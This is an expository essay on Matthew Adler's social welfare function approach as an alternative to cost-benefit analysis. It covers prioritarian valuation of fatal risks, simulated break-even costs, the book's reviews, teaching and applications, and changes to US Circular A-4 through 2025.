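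A coin that puts both people at 9 or both at 1 is a harder case for Adler. Each person still expects 5 and no inequality can result, yet ex post prioritarianism gives this coin the same score as the earlier one, 2.20, and again ranks it below a certain 4 each. A third method, expected EDE prioritarianism, avoids this. It replaces each outcome with its "equally distributed equivalent", the level that would be just as good if everyone had it, and takes the expectation of those levels. For the shared coin the levels are 9 and 1, which average 5, so it ranks above the certain 4. For the earlier coin the level is 3 either way, since ln 3 + ln 3 = ln 9 + ln 1, so the certain option still ranks higher.

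These are the verdicts many people would want, but Adler objects to the EDE method, mainly on practical grounds. It requires the analyst to describe whole outcomes, including people whom the policy doesn't affect, even past generations, while ex post prioritarianism requires knowing only each affected person's own chances. Adler doubts that the shared-fate cases are compelling enough to justify the extra work.

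### Valuing a lower risk of death

The US government uses CBA mainly to regulate fatal risks, so Adler made them the case study in chapter 5 of the 2019 book. *A Better Calculus for Regulators* (Adler 2017) had already compared the methods on a simulated US population. Adler ran the 2019 version on a spreadsheet. The numbers below come from the 2025 book, whose results point the same way as the 2019 chapter's.

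To put a price on safety, CBA uses the value of statistical life (VSL), the rate at which a person trades money for a small reduction in the risk of death. Someone who would give up at most $70 to lower this year's risk by 1 in 100,000 has a VSL of about $7 million. In terms of well-being,

VSL = (expected lifetime well-being if the person survives this year − lifetime well-being if they die now) / (expected well-being from an extra dollar this year).

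A utilitarian counts the well-being at stake. Cost-benefit analysis (CBA) divides that by the well-being an extra dollar would bring the person affected. Since an extra dollar does little for the rich, their value of statistical life (VSL) comes out very high.

In a simple example, two forty-year-olds will live to eighty if they survive this year, one on $10,000 a year and the other on $100,000. If each year of life adds ln(income/1,000) units of well-being, survival is worth about 92 units to the poorer person and 184 to the richer, so a utilitarian values saving the richer person twice as much. Cost-benefit analysis divides each gain by the well-being that person would get from an extra dollar, which gives values of a statistical life of about $921,000 and $18.4 million, a ratio of 20. A prioritarian with γ = 1 values saving them equally, because survival doubles each person's lifetime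 well-being and so raises its logarithm by the same amount. With γ = 2, saving the poorer person counts twice as much.

Age affects the results differently. Compare a twenty-year-old and a sixty-year-old with the same income who would both live to eighty. Survival gives the younger one sixty more years and the older one twenty, so the utilitarian ratio of the value of saving the younger to that of saving the older is 3 to 1. Priority for the worse off raises the ratio to 4.8 with γ = 1 and to 9 with γ = 2, because the younger person would have had a much shorter life if they died now. CBA would also give 3 to 1 if incomes stayed constant through life. But people of twenty usually earn less than they will later, so a dollar now is worth more to them and they will pay less for safety.

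The simulation has 25 groups of equal size, one for each combination of five ages from 20 to 60 and five income levels. Average income after taxes and transfers ranges from $21,961 in the poorest fifth to $134,840 in the richest. Adler adjusts it for age, so that 20-year-olds receive 38% of the average for their fifth and 50-year-olds 131%. Survival chances come from a US life table, adjusted because richer people live longer. The next table gives the value of the same small risk reduction for different people, relative to its value for a 60-year-old in the poorest fifth.

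| Age and income | CBA | Utilitarian | Prioritarian, γ = 1 | Prioritarian, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, poorest fifth | 0.9 | 2.8 | 5.3 | 12.2 |
| 20, richest fifth | 10.5 | 5.2 | 5.3 | 6.6 |
| 40, poorest fifth | 2.2 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 40, richest fifth | 25.3 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| 60, poorest fifth | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 60, richest fifth | 12.6 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 0.7 |

The value of a statistical life (VSL) ranges from about $1.4 million for the poorest twenty-year-olds to $37 million for the richest forty-year-olds. Hammitt and Treich, in *Prioritarianism and Fatality Risk Regulation*, also find that the value of reducing a risk depends far less on income under a utilitarian or prioritarian social welfare function than under cost-benefit analysis, and that it can fall as income rises under a prioritarian one. They add that VSL rises with the risk a person already faces, because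 someone who may not survive the year has less use for money and so will pay more for safety.

### Who benefits and who pays

Adler then compares ten policies that each lower this year's risk of death by an average of 1 in 100,000. The reduction either goes to everyone or is five times as large and goes only to the youngest, oldest, poorest or richest fifth of the population. Everyone pays out of this year's income, either the same amount or the same share. For each policy he calculates a break-even cost, the highest average cost per person at which the policy is no worse than doing nothing. Where the table has two figures, the first is for equal payments and the second for payments in proportion to income.

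| Who gets the risk reduction | CBA | Utilitarian | Prioritarian, γ = 1 | Prioritarian, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | $96 | $50 / $73 | $65 / $105 | $94 / $165 |
| Youngest | $55 | $72 / $105 | $118 / $191 | $223 / $392 |
| Oldest | $64 | $27 / $39 | $24 / $40 | $20 / $37 |
| Poorest | $23 | $36 / $53 | $63 / $102 | $118 / $208 |
| Richest | $270 | $68 / $99 | $66 / $107 | $67 / $118 |

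CBA has one figure in each row because its result does not depend on who pays. The SWFs justify a higher total cost if richer people bear more of it. Most strikingly, CBA would justify almost twelve times as much spending to protect the richest fifth as to protect the poorest. Duke Law's *A more ethical approach to valuing government policies* (2026) includes the elderly among those whose risks CBA can misvalue, but in this simulation the error is in their favour. CBA allows $64 for protecting the oldest group, and none of the SWFs allows more than $40.

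Suppose the policy protects everyone and costs each person $70. It passes CBA, although 15 of the 25 groups would rather not have it. The poorest twenty-year-olds lose the equivalent of $56 each, while the richest forty-year-olds gain the equivalent of $301. A utilitarian and a prioritarian with γ = 1 both reject the policy.

With γ = 2, however, the policy passes, and the break-even cost of $94 is almost the same as CBA's, though for quite different reasons. CBA's figure results from the very high VSLs of the rich. Under ex post prioritarianism, preventing a death now gets extra weight because dying would leave the person with a low lifetime total, whereas the $70 mostly comes out of longer and better lives. For the poorest twenty-year-olds, the implied exchange rate between money and safety is $1.4 million under utilitarianism, which is their own VSL, but $4.7 million with γ = 2.

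Distributional weights cannot reproduce Adler's rule. A weight multiplies a person's safety and money by the same number, so it doesn't change the rate at which they would trade one for the other. Because the rule gives up ex ante Pareto, a regulator who follows it may spend more of poor people's money on their safety than they would choose to spend themselves.

### What the 2025 book adds

These tables use textbook CBA, whereas US regulators generally apply one average VSL, around $10 million, to everybody. Adler also tests this version, using the simulated average of $9.6 million, and the break-even cost becomes $96 for all ten policies. That removes the bias towards the rich in valuing safety, so Adler's most striking numbers are stronger evidence against textbook CBA than against what agencies do. But this method still ignores who pays, and an average can misrepresent the people it covers.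 As a post on OUPblog points out, a policy can look good for someone at average values and still leave him worse off. The poorest twenty-year-olds value the 1-in-100,000 risk reduction at about $14, so a $70 charge harms them even though the average-value method records a benefit of $96.

Another variant assigns the same dollar value to each expected year of life. It allows $145 for protecting the youngest and $56 for the oldest, with little difference between rich and poor. Adler thinks neither variant has a welfarist justification, since both ignore most of what determines how much a person gains from living longer. Their supporters would need a different principle, such as that every life has equal value. Many people hold that principle, but Adler does not assess its merits.

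Adler also tests what happens when people differ in their attitudes to risk. He splits each of the 25 groups in two, gives one half a more cautious utility function, and scales the two functions to agree at yearly incomes of $1,000 and $1 million. Between those points, the cautious half count as better off on the same income. Saving a cautious twenty-year-old in the poorest fifth is then worth 6.1 to a utilitarian, against 2.8 for one in the other half. Fleurbaey objects that attitudes to risk shouldn't affect how good a life was. His objection matters a lot in practice, because on this method one person's safety can count twice as much as that of another person with identical prospects.

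Most of the new philosophy concerns whole lives. The strong priority for the young depends on comparing people's lifetime totals, and Adler defends that approach against views that compare people moment by moment or stage by stage. He argues that a single moment has no definite level of well-being on many theories, and that any division of a life into stages is arbitrary. This priority would seem to put newborns ahead of everyone, since they have had the least life and stand to lose the most. The final chapter therefore treats infant deaths separately and considers leaving a person's earliest years out of the lifetime total.

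## How has the book been received, taught and applied?

Nebel makes the most serious criticism of *Measuring Social Welfare* in a review essay that rejects the Atkinson family of rules. But he also writes that the book "handily achieves" its aims of explaining the SWF framework and arguing that it improves on CBA. He recommends it to advanced undergraduates, graduate students and faculty in philosophy, economics, law, political science and public policy.

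Nebel also thinks the framework should interest more people than Adler's account suggests. Adler presents it as welfarist and consequentialist, which seems to exclude anyone who believes in rights that hold whatever the consequences. But such a person can still think that well-being matters and that one distribution of it is better than another in that respect. A county official who believes that Ben has a right to treatment could use an SWF to compare the clinic and the road on well-being, then decide separately how much the right counts. This makes the framework easier to accept, but it means the SWF no longer settles which policy to choose.

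In her review for *Œconomia*, the economist Antoinette Baujard (2021) observes that how evaluators measure welfare affects how they see a situation, and so what they recommend. She values the SWF framework because it makes the analyst's ethical criteria explicit, which CBA does not. An analyst who uses a γ of 2 has to say so, but CBA doesn't require analysts to mention that adding up dollars is also an ethical choice.

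Baujard regrets that the book does not show how to handle values and information beyond utility and income, although Adler explains that the theory allows it. This seems a fair criticism of the case study on fatal risks. People in Adler's simulation differ in age, income and chances of survival, so someone in constant pain gets the same well-being score as a healthy person with the same income and lifespan. Adler's well-being measure could include pain, but an analyst would need data on how people trade it off against money and years of life.

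The publisher of Adler's book quotes two more reviewers. Nicolas Cote (2020), in *Ethical Theory and Moral Practice*, found it "a stimulating read, full of practical implications". Domenico Moramarco, in *The Journal of Economic Inequality*, thought its sparing use of notation made it accessible to anyone with a little mathematics. Publishers choose favourable lines, so these extracts are little evidence of whether the reviewers had reservations. The law professor Noel Semple (2020) also reviewed the book in the *Erasmus Journal for Philosophy and Economics*, and Campbell Brown (2021), a philosopher at the London School of Economics, reviewed it in *Utilitas*.

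### Teaching

There is little record of the book's use in teaching. Adler used it and his 2012 book as the main texts for *Social Choice Theory*, a weekly seminar at Duke Law in autumn 2019. Students wrote a short reaction paper for each meeting and could criticise one or more chapters of either book in their final paper. The seminar required no advanced mathematics, but Adler warned that students should not be "math phobic".

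Marcus Pivato used the book as the text for a nine-week course at the Centre d'Économie de la Sorbonne in Paris. His reading list includes a work from 2024, so the book was still in use at least five years after it came out. Much of the other reading is on population ethics, which Adler leaves to his last chapter, or on the formal theory of comparing well-being between people. The book seems to have served as an introduction to a more mathematical literature.

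Marc Fleurbaey wrote in an endorsement for the publisher that the field deserves "a central place in all curricula". The two known courses, one of them Adler's own, fall far short of that, but there may be others, since many syllabuses never appear online.

### Applied work

The social welfare function (SWF) method is much older than the book, so a study can use it without drawing on Adler's work. *Prioritarianism in Practice* (2022) is more closely connected to the book, because Adler edited it with Ole Norheim, a physician and ethicist at the University of Bergen, with whom he also founded a research network of the same name. The volume covers taxation, health, education, climate change, fatal risks and the COVID-19 pandemic, among other subjects. Its contributors share Adler's general method but mostly apply it to models from their own fields, so their results do not depend on the 2019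 book.

In the chapter on the pandemic, Maddalena Ferranna, J. P. Sevilla and David Bloom conclude that prioritarians are more likely than utilitarians or users of CBA to favour young and disadvantaged people when vaccines are scarce. In Adler's simulation of fatal risks, with γ set to 2, the same small reduction in risk counted about twelve times as much for a poor 20-year-old as for a poor 60-year-old.

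But a vaccine doesn't reduce everyone's risk by the same amount. COVID-19 was far more than twelve times as deadly for infected 60-year-olds as for infected 20-year-olds. On these figures, even a prioritarian with a γ of 2 would vaccinate the 60-year-old first if both were equally likely to catch it. The extra weight for the young would change the order only between groups with closer risks.

Adler discussed health care in *Social Welfare Functions and Health Policy*, whose abstract Van Tassel (2024) reposted. As in the book, each person's well-being number covers their whole life. Health economists more often use cost-effectiveness analysis, which compares a treatment's cost with the quality-adjusted life years it provides. A year in poor health counts as a fraction of a healthy year, and analysts normally value a quality-adjusted year the same whoever receives it.

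Suppose a treatment can give five more healthy years either to someone who would otherwise die at 30 or to someone who would otherwise die at 75. By the usual count of healthy years, the two uses are equally good. If lifetime well-being is proportional to healthy years lived, a utilitarian agrees, but a prioritarian with a γ of 1 compares ln(35/30) with ln(80/75) and so values treating the younger person about 2.4 times as much. With a γ of 2, the ratio is 5.7. Health economists already have a "fair innings" argument, which holds that people who have had less life have a stronger claim to more of it. An SWF specifies how much stronger that claim is, so people can examine and dispute the figure.

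### Should governments use it only for taxes?

Some economists accept SWFs in theory but think most of government should not use them. The best known, Harvard economist and law professor Louis Kaplow, holds that an SWF is the right foundation for judging policy, but that governments should use it only for taxes and transfers and assess everything else by ordinary CBA.

Suppose a pollution rule is worth $300 to a high earner and $50 to a low earner, and costs each of them $100. The high earner gains $200 and the low earner loses $50, so the rule passes CBA by $150. If a dollar adds ten times as much to the low earner's well-being, a utilitarian would reject the rule. Kaplow would adopt it and adjust taxes at the same time. The government can raise the high earner's taxes by $200 and lower the low earner's by $50, which leaves both as well off as before. It can then make both better off by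 giving each of them half of the remaining $150.

The higher tax does not discourage people from earning more, because at each level of income the tax change takes away only what the rule provides at that level, so the total reward for earning more stays the same. Kaplow applies the same reasoning to policies that help the poor inefficiently. If a rule gives the low earner $100 at a cost of $150 to the high earner, it reduces the reward for earning more just as a tax would, and it wastes $50 that a transfer could have delivered.

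Adler replies that this argument justifies CBA only if the tax change accompanies the policy. An environmental agency cannot rewrite the tax code, and Congress does not pass a matching tax law for every regulation. If the pollution rule takes effect without the tax change, the low earner is $50 worse off. Adler had raised the same objection to Kaldor-Hicks efficiency.

Kaplow's position is stronger over the long run. If Congress aims for a particular distribution of income and eventually adjusts taxes to reach it, it may later undo anything an agency does to help the poor. Whether Congress behaves like this is an empirical question. But even an ideal income tax could not do everything Adler wants. A tax refund cannot help someone who has already died young, and a 20-year-old and a 60-year-old with the same income may have very different claims to protection from a fatal risk.

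### Who may choose the rule?

Adler thinks that legislators and elected presidents may choose which SWF an agency uses, but that unelected officials generally may not. In his simulation, the safety policy that costs everyone $70 fails with a γ of 1 and passes with a γ of 2, so a civil servant who chose γ would be settling an ethical question for people who could not vote them out.

Civil servants could still do most of the analysis. They could estimate a policy's effects on each group, convert them into well-being, and report the results for several values of γ. An elected official would then choose among them.

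Adler's restriction is difficult to apply consistently. An official who, without instructions, defaults to cost-benefit analysis is also choosing a rule. Someone must also choose the well-being measure's fixed points and its zero, and those choices can change a ranking as much as the choice of γ can. If only elected officials may choose γ, it is hard to see why an agency's economists should be free to choose the zero.

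### Circular A-4

US presidents already tell agencies how to evaluate regulations, partly through Circular A-4, the guidance on regulatory analysis from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). In November 2023, under President Joe Biden, OMB replaced the 2003 version with one that allowed agencies to use distributional weights.

According to Febrizio, Hay and Xie's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2025), the recommended weights assumed that the value of an extra dollar falls by about 1.4% when a person's income rises by 1%. Agencies had discretion, but they still had to present the traditional estimate, in which every dollar counts the same, and were not to treat the weighted estimate as the main one if it was less informative. OMB removed much of the draft's discussion of how to value a statistical life because it considered the issues unsettled.

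With these weights, a dollar counts about 25 times as much for someone with an income of $10,000 as for someone with $100,000. For the same two people, an Atkinson rule with a γ of 1 gave a ratio of 20 when well-being was the logarithm of income. Yet the official weights gave no special priority to the worse off. *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (2025) explains that they rested on the marginal utility of income, the benefit a person gets from an extra dollar. A utilitarian who thinks this benefit falls quickly as income rises can therefore favour the poor more than a prioritarian who thinks it falls slowly.

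There is no evidence that Adler's book influenced the revision. Cass Sunstein, who once ran the OMB office that reviews regulations, praised the book for its "implications for actual practice", but that doesn't show that the office relied on it. The idea of using the weights is also older than the book, since the British Treasury included them in its guidance in 2003.

The revision took effect on 1 March 2024 for proposed rules and on 1 January 2025 for most final rules, according to the archived White House's *Regulatory Matters*. On 31 January 2025, in the executive order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), President Donald Trump instructed OMB to revoke the new circular and restore the 2003 version. Febrizio and colleagues date the change to February. In April, OMB's director, Russell Vought, replaced the 2023 version of the separate guidance on federal programmes with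 the 1992 version, in the memorandum *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025).

Agencies therefore work under the 2003 circular again. It calls for a separate description of how benefits and costs fall on different groups, but provides no weights for combining those effects into one total. Trump's order also directed agencies to identify at least ten existing regulations for repeal whenever they propose a new one, and to keep the total added cost of regulation in fiscal year 2025 well below zero. These limits concern costs, so a regulation could do well under both CBA and an SWF and still conflict with them.

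The order also restored a 2018 agreement on White House review of tax regulations, which is nearly the reverse of what Kaplow recommends. He would use an SWF for taxes and keep CBA for other policies, but the White House requires CBA for some tax rules too. In an article that Speck (2026) excerpts in *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates*, Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center object that the required analysis does not give useful guidance for such rules. Many of these rules mainly move money between people, which CBA's total does not reflect.
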